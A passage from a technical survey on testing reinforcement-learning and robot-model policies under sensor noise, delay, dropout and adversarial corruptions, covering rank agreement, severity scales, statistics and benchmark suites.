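Liu and colleagues also rank TD3 as the most robust algorithm across both groups of attacks, which seems to contradict this. But their white-box ranking includes the attack on actions, which at low budgets increased TD3's reward by almost 100%, mainly because of Ant. In an average, a large gain under one attack can offset losses under two others. SAC, by contrast, did well against black-box attacks but lost a large part of its reward under the attack on actions, even at a small budget.

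This is limited evidence against rank agreement. The black-box budgets were percentages of readings or actions, while the white-box budgets came from earlier papers, so the two groups were not equally severe, and that alone might have changed the order. As with the flickering Atari games, the scores are percentages of each policy's own clean reward, so ranking the policies by raw reward may give a different order.

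The black-box attacks can be understood as rescaling each reading, which connects them to other corruptions. An attack that subtracts 25% of a reading leaves the policy with three quarters of the true value, and one that subtracts 100% leaves it with zero, as in a permanent blackout. Adding the same percentages multiplies the reading by 1.25 or 2. On every robot except Ant, attacks that subtracted were generally the most harmful and those that added were the least harmful. The damage from attacks on readings also levelled off at larger budgets, as we would expect once the policy has little useful information left to lose.

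Liu and colleagues suggest that SAC and TD3 did well under black-box attacks because both algorithms keep two estimates of each action's value to avoid overestimating it, and because both include some randomness in training. But Liu and colleagues did not test either explanation, and neither accounts for TD3's sensitivity to white-box attacks on the readings.

### A case where two tests mostly agreed

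In an earlier driving experiment, random and adversarial tests ranked six policies in almost the same order. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained the policies to drive a simulated car around a racetrack. They then let another agent take one action for every ten the policy took. This agent acted either at random or according to a strategy it had learned for causing crashes. The experiment corrupted actions rather than observations, but the same question about rank agreement applies.

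One policy was an ordinary DQN. The other five used an ensemble of ten value estimates, and some of these policies had trained with random or adversarial interference. The "risk-averse" versions also avoided actions on which the estimates disagreed. The table gives each policy's average penalty for crashing or getting stuck, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | No interference | Random interference | Adversarial interference |
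|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random training | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, adversarial training | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Risk-averse ensemble, random training | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Risk-averse ensemble, adversarial training | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The six policies form 15 pairs, and 14 of them rank in the same order under random and adversarial interference. The plain DQN ranks last in both tests, and the risk-averse ensemble with adversarial training ranks first. In the remaining pair, the risk-averse ensemble with random training had a slightly smaller penalty than the ordinary ensemble with adversarial training under random interference, but twice the penalty under adversarial interference.

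The high agreement may partly reflect the choice of policies. Several are improved versions of others in the group, so most tests can detect the differences in quality. Tests that agree about clearly worse policies may still disagree about two good ones, as with the two controllers in the theoretical example. Pan and colleagues also report the best penalties for each policy without a measure of uncertainty, so the order of policies with similar values is unreliable.

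The table also provides some evidence on transfer, because it includes an ensemble trained without interference. Adversarial training improved the ensemble's penalty under random interference from −1.1 to −0.5. Random training improved it only to −1.0, even though it used the same kind of interference as the test. In the adversarial test, random training improved the penalty from −2.5 to −2.1. Unlike in the Atari experiments, adversarial training was also the better preparation for the milder, random interference. However, the random and adversarial interference took the same form and occurred equally often.

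### Robot models under many kinds of change

Since 2025, researchers have tested vision-language-action models under many kinds of change. Most of these tests build on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varies seven factors: camera position, the robot's starting state, the instruction, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. Only some of these are observation corruptions. Moving the camera changes only the observation, for example, while rearranging the objects changes the true state.

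Models can rank differently under an observation corruption than under a change in the task itself, such as a different starting state. With sensor noise, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in about 76% of tasks, compared with about 50% for a variant called OFT_w. With a different starting state, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only about 32% and OFT_w in about 39%.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, models trained on more varied data also tended to do better under several kinds of change, which suggests a shared cause of robustness. Two tests might agree for that reason even if neither involved anything the models had trained on. Altered instructions caused a relatively small average drop, partly because the models made little use of the instructions and inferred the task from the image. A small drop can therefore mean that the model wasn't using the information, as with a policy that ignores a noisy sensor.

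Later results on the same benchmark also vary by type of change. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its method had the highest overall success rate in its comparison, 87.8%, which is 2.1 percentage points above π0.5. The method ranked first for changes in the starting state and instruction, but π0.5 and another model, X-VLA, did better when the background changed.

The effect of a training method can also depend on the model it starts from. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares a method called JAM with a baseline on 1,506 tasks, with one attempt per task. With Ovis-U1 as the starting model, JAM alone succeeded in 71 tasks with a changed camera position, and the baseline alone in 9. With Wan as the starting model, the numbers were 31 and 28, a difference that could be due to chance. JAM's clearest gain with Wan was on tasks that changed the robot's starting state, where JAM alone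 succeeded in 45 and the baseline alone in 10. With Ovis-U1, the starting state was the only factor for which JAM brought no improvement.

This comparison shows that improvement under one type of change poorly predicts improvement under another, even when the training method stays the same. It does not measure cross-family transfer, because it does not isolate training against one type of change, and it does not measure rank agreement across a large group of policies.

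*RobustVLA* (2025) provides evidence of positive transfer. It tests a model called π0 under 17 kinds of perturbation, using a training method with one part that protects against altered inputs and another that protects against errors in the actions. Training with only the input part also made the model more robust to two perturbations of the actions, random noise and a constant bias. The full method improved robustness to all 17 perturbations, by 14.0% on average, and did better than either part alone under 14 of them.

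According to *RobustVLA*, altered inputs lead to wrong actions, so learning to recover from wrong actions also helps with altered inputs. In the other direction, action errors bring the robot into unfamiliar situations, and training on altered inputs prepares it for unfamiliar readings. This transfer depends on the closed loop, so it could not occur in an image classifier.

Training on varied conditions did not always have this effect. In the same study, a standard method that randomises the training conditions improved robustness to some observation noise but failed under most changes to the environment and the instruction. The suggested reason is that the model had adapted to a few easy perturbations. Adding more corruptions to training may not help if the model mainly learns to handle the easiest ones.

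*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) groups its tests by the part of the robot's control system they affect, and the weakest part differs between models. UniVLA did worst when the images changed, retaining 39.5% of its performance, while AVA-VLA did worst when the readings of the robot's own body changed, retaining 41.9%. π0.5 was more even, retaining between 66.7% and 69.7% for instructions, body readings and actions.

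In *LIBERO-MOR*, delayed actions did more damage than lost actions for every model at the chosen settings, though a shorter delay or a higher loss rate might reverse this. The result doesn't show that the models rank in the same order on both tests, because the model that copes best with delayed actions may still differ from the one that copes best with lost actions.

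## How severe should each corruption be, and how should the results be scored?

Noise level, dropout probability, delay in steps and attack budget have no common unit, so "more robust to noise than to delay" has no meaning until the evaluator decides which noise level corresponds to which delay. Any comparison or average across types of corruption requires such a decision, but comparing policies under one type doesn't, because every policy faces the same severities.

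Putting every type of corruption on a scale from 0 to 1 hides the fact that the same value can represent different severities. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) uses such a scale to test programs that detect faults. At 0.5, the noise is half as large as each reading's normal spread, each reading has a 40% chance of becoming zero, and the delay is five steps. These three settings need not be equally severe. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a benchmark of household robot tasks, orders its levels within each type of change but does not assume that they are equivalent across types.

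Corruptions of the same size in the same unit can still differ in severity. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* tests noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the simulated two-legged runner. Adding the noise to the readings lowered the return from 5,751 to 901, while adding it to the actions lowered the return only to 3,790.

### Severities measured on the hardware

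An engineer with access to the robot can measure how severe its faults are. Sensor readings taken while the robot is motionless show the noise, message logs show how often and how long readings go missing, and time stamps show the delay. The evaluator can then test each type of corruption at its typical level and at a level the robot exceeds 1% of the time. An attack budget can't be measured this way, but the largest error that a monitoring program would miss is a reasonable substitute.

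Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, put different faults in a simulated robot arm on one scale by replaying fixed sequences of commands and measuring how far each fault moved the hand from its intended path. Their three levels correspond to errors of about 10, 20 and 40 millimetres. On this scale, a lag of 130 milliseconds is as severe as commands that are 8.3% too strong. However, a policy would correct part of the error, while replayed commands never respond to it. The method also doesn't work for sensor faults, because the replayed commands don't depend on the readings.

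Measured ranges apply to one robot, and logs may contain no examples of a rare fault. Equally realistic severities may also reduce performance by very different amounts. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models under 11 hardware faults, each at five levels from everyday drift to a markedly different setup. At the middle level, the average success rate was 93.1% with noise on the reported arm position but 44.8% with the main camera moved. This difference is useful to an engineer with that robot if both faults are equally likely, but it does not show that the models are better at handling noise in general.

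### Severities that do equal damage to a reference policy

Researchers who test image classifiers often measure severity by the damage to a reference model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) divides a classifier's errors under each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes a version that counts only the errors a corruption adds:

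relative error = (tested model's added errors) / (reference model's added errors).

*RDumb* (2023) sets the severities in advance so that a baseline classifier is about 34%, 17% or 2% accurate. For a control policy, the evaluator could raise the noise, the dropout probability and the delay until each reduces the reference policy's return by 20%.

The result depends on the reference controller. If it corrects a tenth of the line-following robot's distance from the line at each step, white noise needs a standard deviation of 44 centimetres to move the robot as far from the line as a constant offset of 10 centimetres does. If it corrects the whole distance, the noise needs a standard deviation of only 10 centimetres. Using the first controller as the reference would therefore make the noise test more than four times as severe.

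Sometimes no matching severity exists. Cui and colleagues fully corrupted the arm position reported to the model OpenVLA-OFT, and its success rate on one set of tasks stayed at 97%, most likely because it locates the arm by camera. No amount of noise on that reading would lower its success rate by 20%, and a relative error that uses this model as its reference would divide by almost zero. Delay can cause the opposite problem. The sharp controller from the theoretical example becomes unstable with a delay of just one step, so no whole number of steps lowers its performance by 20%.

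### Severities that change the actions equally

Another method requires no new episodes. The evaluator corrupts recorded readings, calculates how much the policy's actions change, and adjusts the severity of each corruption family until the average change is the same for all of them.

The effect of a wrong action depends on when it happens. *RACE* (2026) disturbed one trained policy as a robot put a lid on a box, either slightly throughout the task or more strongly while the robot aligned the lid. The average error was the same in both cases. Across 50 pairs of episodes with identical starting states, the disturbance during alignment lowered the success rate more.

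The effect also depends on whether successive errors cancel. If the line-following robot corrects a tenth of the distance at each step, white noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres and a constant offset of 10 centimetres both change each action by about 1 centimetre. But in closed loop, the offset takes the robot more than four times as far from the line. Recordings can also understate the effect of delay. If a policy is holding the pole still in the recording, late readings barely change its actions, but in use they could start a growing oscillation.

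Measured ranges are therefore the best choice when the robot exists. A benchmark without a particular robot has to rely on reference policies, and should use several to show how much the choice of policy affects the results. Equal action changes are enough to find a starting range, but not to support a claim about which corruption family a policy handles better.

### Degradation curves that cross

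A degradation curve shows the average return J(c) at each severity c, starting with the clean return J(0). The task should still be solvable at the highest severity. Cui and colleagues check that, in each condition, at least one model or a controller that knows the fault has succeeded.

Testing at one severity is not enough because the policy that performs better can change as severity changes. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, compared plain PPO with a recurrent version on cart-pole, both trained without noise. The test used five training seeds and 100 episodes per noise level.

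| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent PPO's return minus plain PPO's | −229 | −248 | −259 | −63 | +121 | +132 |

An evaluator who tested only at a noise level of 0.2 would choose plain PPO, but at 0.5 would choose the recurrent version. Measured noise ranges would help an evaluator choose between these levels. On the angle reading, a standard deviation of 0.3 radians is 17°, more than the 12° at which the episode ends. The recurrent policy does better only at noise levels that would make an angle sensor nearly useless.

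The thesis is a small illustration, not strong evidence about memory. It gives the training noise of its other two versions as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, and it is inconsistent about which version was the most robust. But other studies also show rankings changing with severity. Glossop and colleagues found that SAC scored higher than PPO under small constant offsets but failed quickly as the offsets grew. *A Unified Taxonomy* lists returns for two methods, SVEA and SRM, in a driving simulator with changed weather and lighting. SVEA's return was higher at the easy level (98 versus 90) but lower at the hard level (22 versus 45).

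### Reducing a curve to one number

The normalised area under the degradation curve is the average share of the clean return that a policy keeps:

A = (1/c_max) · ∫ J(c)/J(0) dc, from c = 0 to c_max.

A policy that loses no return under corruption scores 1. But dividing by each policy's own clean return favours policies that performed poorly without corruption. Rodić's recurrent policy had a return of about 270 without noise and about 290 at the highest noise level. According to the thesis's results section, it had the largest normalised area of the four versions on cart-pole, although its return averaged about 100 points less than plain PPO's over the whole noise range.

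The area also depends on where the range ends. If the recurrent policy kept its 132-point lead up to a standard deviation of 1, extending the test that far would give it the higher average return.

In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz (2026) avoid the first problem by using the same scale for every policy. A random policy's return counts as 0, and the highest return from any episode by any algorithm counts as 1. This also works when returns are negative, as in many control tasks. They trained and tested policies at delays of up to 16 steps, with 20 seeds and 20 episodes per seed. On the two-legged walker, SAC had a higher clean return than PPO (3,582 versus 1,529) but a smaller area (0.013 versus 0.102).

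Multiplying the area by the range makes it easier to interpret. On a pole-balancing task, where both algorithms were perfect without delay, PPO's area of 0.215 is equivalent to perfect performance up to 3.4 steps of delay and zero performance beyond that. SAC's 0.023 corresponds to only 0.4 steps. The score still gives half its weight to delays between 8 and 16 steps, which matter little for a robot with a delay of one or two steps.

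The half-loss severity is the lowest severity at which the return has fallen halfway from its clean value to a random policy's. It has the same unit as the corruption, so an engineer can divide it by the level measured on the robot. Suppose a policy's half-loss severity is 6 centimetres for noise and 80 milliseconds for delay, and the robot has 2 centimetres of noise and 40 milliseconds of delay. The policy can then tolerate three times the robot's noise but only twice its delay, so in that sense it is more robust to noise than to delay on this robot. If a half loss is unacceptable, the evaluator can use the lowest acceptable return as the threshold instead.

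None of these scores measures how often the policy fails. An average of 250 steps on cart-pole could mean that every episode lasts 250 steps, or that half last 500 and the rest end almost at once. The failure rate, the share of episodes that end in a fall or collision, distinguishes the two cases.

### What an average across families hides

Cui and colleagues average each model's success rate over their 11 faults. For the six models with the highest averages, the table compares this average with the model's lowest success rate under any single fault.

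| Model | Average success (%) | Lowest success (%) | Most harmful fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.6 | 67.4 | Wrist camera shifted |
| Cosmos Policy | 80.8 | 41.9 | Wrong control rate |
| OFT-Plus | 79.6 | 60.8 | Robot base moved |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.1 | 58.9 | Robot base moved |
| π0 | 75.2 | 57.5 | Main camera moved |
| X-VLA | 71.0 | 29.5 | Main camera moved |

Cosmos Policy ranks second by average score but fifth when policies are compared by their worst fault. The average would be a poor basis for choosing it for a controller that runs at an unusual rate.

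The average can also exaggerate how broad an improvement is. OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but received further training on altered images, which raised its average by 3.5 points. Almost all of the gain came from the three tests of the main camera. On the other eight faults, the two models differ by less than 2 points. The average gain would have been even larger if the benchmark had included more camera tests.

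The score on the worst corruption family is therefore worth reporting next to the average, but it also depends on the severities chosen. Doubling every delay could make delay the worst family for all policies. Readers need the full table of results by family and severity to check either number.

Success rates can hide differences between individual episodes. Sawada and Kasahara tested six changes separately and then all at once, from the same 400 starting configurations. Some episodes succeeded under every separate change but failed under the combination, while others failed under at least one separate change but succeeded under the combination. In one case, these two groups made up 29% of the episodes but nearly cancelled out in the success rate. Evaluators can detect this only if they use the same starting configurations in every test and keep the result of each episode.

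### How many episodes and training runs

A policy that fails in a fraction p of episodes has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n episodes without a failure. For n = 100 and p = 3%, this is about 5%, so a perfect record over 100 episodes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 3%. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate of 28%, according to a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). Many robot studies do not report enough information for this calculation. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands stated how many trials their success rates came from.

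Comparing two policies takes more episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task for differences smaller than 10 percentage points. But 100 episodes give a margin of error of about ±10 points for one policy with a success rate near 50%, too wide to separate two similar policies reliably. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

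Episodes from the same training run are not independent evidence about a training method. With K runs and N episodes per run, the variance of the average return is

b²/K + w²/(K·N),

where b is the standard deviation between runs and w the standard deviation between episodes of one run. Suppose b is 50 and w is 100. Five runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 22.8. Ten times as many episodes lower it only to 22.4, whereas ten runs with 100 episodes each lower it to 16.1.

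A test with four corruption families, five severities, five training seeds and 100 episodes per combination takes 10,000 episodes per method, plus 500 on clean readings. This is easy for cart-pole in simulation, but on a physical robot, at one minute per episode, it would take about a week of continuous operation. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes sequential methods for such cases, in which the evaluator examines results as they arrive and stops once they are clear. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every batch would produce too many false positives.

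Testing 20 combinations of corruption family and severity also makes it more likely that at least one result is misleading by chance. If a policy completes 100 episodes without failure under each combination, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3% for any one combination chosen in advance, but about 6% if the limits must hold for all 20 at once.

Standard error bars can understate the uncertainty when there are few runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculated several kinds of 95% confidence interval from ten runs of DQN on a navigation task, and four of them missed the average of 250 runs. A method with weaker assumptions included that average, but its intervals are extremely wide. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends reporting intervals and using the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half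 of the scores, which varies less than the median. In robustness tests, the interquartile mean discards the lowest quarter of the scores, where the failures are, so an evaluator who uses it should also report the failure rate and the worst training run.

### Measuring rank agreement

To test whether two families rank policies in the same order, an evaluator can compare every pair of policies. Kendall's rank correlation is

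τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In Pan and colleagues' driving experiment, 14 of 15 pairs kept their order, so τ was 0.87.

The results of Cui and colleagues allow the same calculation for eight models, which form 28 pairs.

| Two faults | Same order | Opposite order | Tied | τ |
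|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera turned; main camera moved | 24 | 2 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Main camera moved; commands executed in a rotated direction | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Noise on the reported arm position; wrong control rate | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0.04 |

The models rank similarly under the two camera faults, but their ranking under noise has almost nothing in common with their ranking under the control-rate fault. Since the noise barely lowered performance, the ranking under noise mostly reflects how good the models were without any fault.

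A correlation can be positive only because weak models are included. Five of the eight models succeed in 96.6% to 97.6% of tasks when there is no fault. With only these five, the correlation in the middle row falls from 0.43 to −0.40, so the positive value came from including the other three, which did worse on most tests. An evaluator should repeat the calculation with policies that have similar clean returns.

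But five or eight policies are too few to settle the question. If two rankings of n policies are unrelated, τ still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) ).

For unrelated rankings, the standard deviation of Kendall's tau is 0.41 with five policies, 0.29 with eight and 0.13 with 30. A correlation of −0.40 between two rankings of five policies is therefore well within the range of chance. With 30 policies, unrelated rankings would be unlikely to produce a correlation beyond about ±0.25. The policies should come from different methods, because differences between 30 training runs of one algorithm would mostly reflect luck in training.

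Errors in the scores also lower the agreement. On the benchmark's longest tasks, π0.5 kept first place in only 65% of the rankings that Cui and colleagues made by resampling the tasks. An evaluator can estimate this effect by splitting one family's episodes in half and calculating τ between the halves. If τ is only 0.6 between two halves of the same noise test, a τ of 0.5 between noise and delay is close to the highest value the data could show.

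## Which corruptions should an evaluation include?

The right corruptions depend on what the evaluation is for. An engineer who wants to predict how a robot will behave in service needs to test the faults that its sensors, cables and radio links can have. A security tester needs an adversary with clearly stated access. A researcher who compares learning algorithms mainly needs corruptions that others can reproduce exactly, even if they don't match the faults of any particular robot.

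### Predicting behaviour in service

A fault log shows how often each corruption occurs, so the engineer can weight the test results accordingly. Suppose a delivery robot's log covers 1,000 trips: 900 without a fault, 80 with a short loss of the radio link and 20 with a frozen wheel sensor. In testing, a new policy succeeds in 99% of episodes without a fault, 90% with a link loss and 20% with a frozen sensor. Its expected success rate in service is

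0.90 × 99% + 0.08 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 96.7%.

The plain average of the three results is 69.7%, which is far too pessimistic. The weighting also shows where to improve the policy, since the frozen sensor affects only 2% of trips but causes almost half of the expected failures.

A log cannot rule out a fault, because one that never occurred in 1,000 trips may still affect up to 0.3% of all trips, at 95% confidence. For a robot that makes 50 trips a day, that is up to about one trip a week. Engineers therefore also go through the hardware part by part and ask what the policy would receive if each part failed, a procedure called failure mode and effects analysis. The log also depends on which controller was running, because a robot that stops in a dead zone, like the one in the blackout experiment, prolongs its own outage.

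How much a corruption alters an observation is a poor guide to how much it harms performance. Chen and colleagues adapted the robot model π0.5 to put a battery into a computer mouse, then tested it under eight kinds of change. The strongest blur altered the images by 13% and reduced the model's performance to a third. Changes in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much but barely affected performance.

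### Stating what an attacker can do

A security test needs to specify which readings the attacker can change, by how much and when, and what the attacker knows about the policy. The attacks in Mohan and colleagues' library calculate gradients through the policy's network, so they represent an attacker who has a copy of it. In Robust-Gymnasium, the suite by Gu and colleagues, a large language model can generate false readings from the current state and the reward, which represents an attacker who can observe how well the robot is doing but has no access to its network.

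Someone who jams a radio link may have neither kind of knowledge. Jamming delays or blocks readings but does not replace them with chosen false values, so a suitable test is a dropout at the worst possible time. Slightly changing every joint angle would test an attack that this person cannot carry out.

Defences can themselves introduce corruptions. One of the seven defences in Mohan and colleagues' library replaces a suspicious reading with the most recent clean one. An attacker who keeps triggering it could freeze the reading the policy receives, even if no false value gets through. A security test of a policy with this defence should therefore include frozen readings.

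### Comparing algorithms on public settings

A fair comparison requires testing every algorithm on the same corruptions at the same severities. Chen and colleagues train each algorithm by its own procedure, freeze the resulting policies and test them all on the same settings, using five training seeds and 20 episodes per seed in each setting.

An evaluation should also include corruptions that the algorithms were not designed for. The 17 robust algorithms in Chen and colleagues' library target changes in physics, observations or the appearance of the task, and none mainly targets delay. But in their test of a hopping robot, delay alone reduced the score by about two thirds. The algorithms' intended targets also did not fully predict their strengths. One that trains against false observations also did best when the actions were disturbed.

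Results for the same family of corruption may not be comparable across benchmarks. In *LIBERO-MOR*, noise on the robot arm's reported position left the models with 39.1% of their clean performance on average, compared with 47.7% for delayed actions and 70.2% for lost actions. In Cui and colleagues' tests, noise on the same reading did little harm, but the two benchmarks used different models and different amounts of noise.

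The baseline also needs a precise definition. *MSK-Bench* (2026), which tests controllers for a simulated human body with muscles, reports a success rate in the training environment with that environment's usual noise. This differs from the success rate at the zero point of its separate noise test, so a policy's calculated performance loss under noise can depend on which rate is used as the baseline.

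### A broad standard set or a short list

A broad standard set of corruptions may reveal unexpected weaknesses, and it allows comparisons between laboratories. It also prevents developers from leaving out the faults their policy handles badly. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the model AVA-VLA did slightly better than CogACT without corruption (95% versus 94%) but worse on average across the corruptions (49.7% versus 58.3%).

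The main constraint is the number of episodes. Testing one finished policy on all 220 settings in Chen and colleagues' largest comparison, with 20 episodes each, takes 4,400 episodes. On a physical robot, at one minute per episode, that would be about three days of continuous operation. Even then, 20 successes in 20 episodes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so the test would provide little information about any single setting.

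An engineer could spend the same 4,400 episodes on 11 settings taken from the robot's fault record, with 400 episodes each. If the policy never failed in a setting, the upper bound on its failure rate there would be about 0.7%. This is much more useful to someone who must decide whether to deploy the robot, but it doesn't measure robustness to faults that are not on the list. The list also needs updating when the hardware changes, and two companies with different lists can't compare their results.

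The two approaches work well together. An evaluator can run the broad set in simulation, with few episodes per setting, to look for unexpected failures. The evaluator can then add any realistic fault that causes a large loss to the short list, and use most of the remaining episodes to test that list.

### What public test suites offer

The table compares the corruptions available in seven suites. The row for safe-control-gym covers only the tests by Glossop and colleagues. This simulator was used for the disturbance-shape experiments described earlier. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tests robot arms that rely on cameras.

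| Suite | Tasks | Noise or offsets on readings | Lost or frozen readings | Delay | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| realworldrl-suite (2020) | Cart-pole and walking robots | Gaussian noise | Both, with adjustable duration | Readings, actions and rewards | None |
| safe-control-gym (2022 tests) | Cart-pole | White noise, steps, impulses and waves | None | None | Opponents during training |
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | Over 60, from simple games to humanoids | Gaussian or uniform noise, constant offset | None | None | Large language model |
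| RobustRLlib (2026) | Walking, manipulation, navigation and driving | Noise and bias | Missing readings | Readings, actions and control rate | Bounded attacks |
| RoAd-RL (2026) | Lunar landing and driving | None built in as a test | None | None | Three gradient attacks |
| *LIBERO-VPro* | Robot arm with cameras | Temporary image noise | Blackouts and missing camera views | Outdated images | None |
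| *MSK-Bench* | Human body with muscles | Observation noise | None | None | None |

RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues' library, is the only suite here with an entry in every column. It is a sensible starting point for comparing algorithms, but evaluators still have to check how long its outages last and how strong its attacks are. The realworldrl-suite has more detailed sensor faults than most of the newer suites but no adversary. Some new suites, such as *MSK-Bench*, still corrupt the readings only with noise.

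A large suite may still have few test cases per setting. *LIBERO-VPro* has 96 settings and 3,296 test cases, or about 34 cases per setting. If a model attempts each case once, a success rate near 50% in one setting has a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points.

### Robust-Gymnasium's results and code

Gu and colleagues tested PPO and SAC on a simulated two-legged runner with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.10 or 0.15. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the policies had trained without it. The paper shows these results as curves, but for the same kind of test, the figures from *A Unified Taxonomy* in the previous section amount to an 84% loss with noise of 0.10 on the readings.

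In another experiment, Gu and colleagues corrupted the readings given to a PPO policy for the four-legged Ant robot. False readings generated by a large language model did more damage than random noise drawn uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500 steps. Their single-robot experiments typically used three training seeds, so small differences between the curves may be due to chance.

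The uniform noise in this comparison is unusual because it is always positive, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.17. When the test applies it at every step, it is mostly a constant offset, so it would mainly test whether a policy can handle a bias.

Gu and colleagues mention time delays as a reason observations may be wrong, but their four kinds of disturbance are random noise, adversarial changes, changes to the robot and changes to its surroundings. The example code in Robust-Gymnasium's *Observation Disruptor* documentation offers Gaussian noise, uniform noise, a constant offset and the language model, but has no option for delays or dropouts.

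The code also differs from the usual Gaussian test. At each corrupted step, it draws one random number and adds it to every reading. The Ant robot's 27 readings, which include angles and velocities, therefore all rise or fall by the same amount. Suppose a policy's action depends on the readings through weights w(1), w(2) and so on. The noise in its action then has a standard deviation of

σ·√( w(1)² + w(2)² + … ) with independent noise, and

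σ·| w(1) + w(2) + … | with shared noise.

If one policy responds to the difference between two readings (weights of 1 and −1) and another to their sum (weights of 1 and 1), independent noise disturbs both actions by 1.4σ. Shared noise cancels in the first policy but disturbs the second by 2σ. The ranking of two policies can therefore depend on this one line of code. If the experiments with the two-legged runner used the same method, their results may not apply to sensors with independent noise.

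The language model's attack may also exceed its budget, because the code prompts the model to keep its changes within a range but passes on its output without checking it. Some of the extra damage could come from larger errors rather than better-chosen ones. An evaluator can fix both problems by drawing a separate random number for each reading and clipping any change that exceeds the budget.

The *Disruptor Modules* page of Robust-Gymnasium's documentation contains the full code for the Ant robot. A single setting selects whether the noise affects the readings, the actions, the reward or the robot itself, so this example cannot apply noise to the readings and actions together. According to the paper, users can combine disturbances, but they would have to change this code first.

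### Why corruptions should also be combined

Physical faults often cause several corruptions at once. In poor light, a camera may need a longer exposure, which makes its images older and more blurred. A weak radio link can turn lost readings into late ones by resending each lost message until it arrives. If each attempt takes one step and 30% of attempts fail, 30% of readings are at least one step late and 9% at least two.

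A controller can pass separate tests for two corruptions and fail when both occur together. This can happen with the gentle controller from the theoretical example, which subtracts half the reading from a state that otherwise grows by 20% per step. In an original calculation with white noise of standard deviation σ, the state's typical deviation from its target is 0.70σ without delay, 0.96σ with a one-step delay and 2.10σ with a two-step delay. With a two-step delay and no noise, the state slowly returns to the target. If the limit on the typical deviation is 1.5σ, the controller passes the noise test and the delay test but fails the combined test.

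This happens because the delay leaves the loop close to instability. Each disturbance then dies out slowly, and new noise arrives long before the effects of the old noise have gone.

The combined challenges of the realworldrl-suite show the same problem on a larger scale. At the mildest level, each of the eight disturbances Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose did little harm alone, but together they left D4PG with only 11% of its return on the humanoid. Eight independent losses of 5% each would leave 66%, and each loss would have to be 24% to leave only 11%. So the disturbances probably made each other worse on the humanoid, although some of the loss may reflect difficulty in learning, because the agents also trained under them.

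Chen and colleagues tested combinations of disturbances based on published work with physical robots. For the hopping robot, they combined changes in physics and motors with outside forces and delay. For a robot that pushes objects, they combined changes in physics, observations and control rate, and also moved the goal. In both tasks, the combination did more harm than any of its parts, and the strongest algorithms fell below half their normal score. But this doesn't show that the disturbances amplified each other. Delay alone reduced the hopping robot's score to about a third, so any further harm would have made the combination worse than its parts. Comparing the combined loss with the product of the separate losses would be more informative.

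*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) combines image noise with blocked parts of the image and introduces both partway through an episode. In one experiment with the model X-VLA, half of the 300 cases had 8% of the image blocked and noise with a standard deviation of 24. The other half had 16% blocked and noise with a standard deviation of 36. The robot first completes an episode without the fault, then repeats the same actions from the same start until the fault begins, so that it is in the same situation when the fault appears. But the noise and the blocked area increase together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

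Testing every combination is rarely practical. Six corruption families, each either absent or at one of three severities, give 4,096 combinations. Testing only the 15 possible pairs, at one severity each, is manageable. An evaluator who knows the system can do better by combining corruptions that share a physical cause, such as a weak communication link or poor lighting.

### A plan for a legged robot

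The following plan is for an imaginary four-legged robot whose policy chooses motor commands 50 times a second, so one step is 20 milliseconds. Suppose its logs show that sensor readings typically reach the policy after 40 milliseconds (two steps) and that its internal data link occasionally drops out for up to 200 milliseconds (ten steps). The other severities are illustrative, and an engineer would replace them with measurements from the robot.

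| Corruption | Normal level | Severe level | What a large loss would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise on joint angles and body tilt | 0.5° | 1.5° | The policy overreacts to single readings |
| Constant tilt offset, tested in each direction | 1° | 3° | The policy relies on errors that cancel |
| Observation delay | 2 steps (40 ms) | 4 steps (80 ms) | Its corrections are too sharp for the delay |
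| Link loss at a random moment; all readings freeze | 2 steps (40 ms) | 10 steps (200 ms) | It can't manage without new readings |
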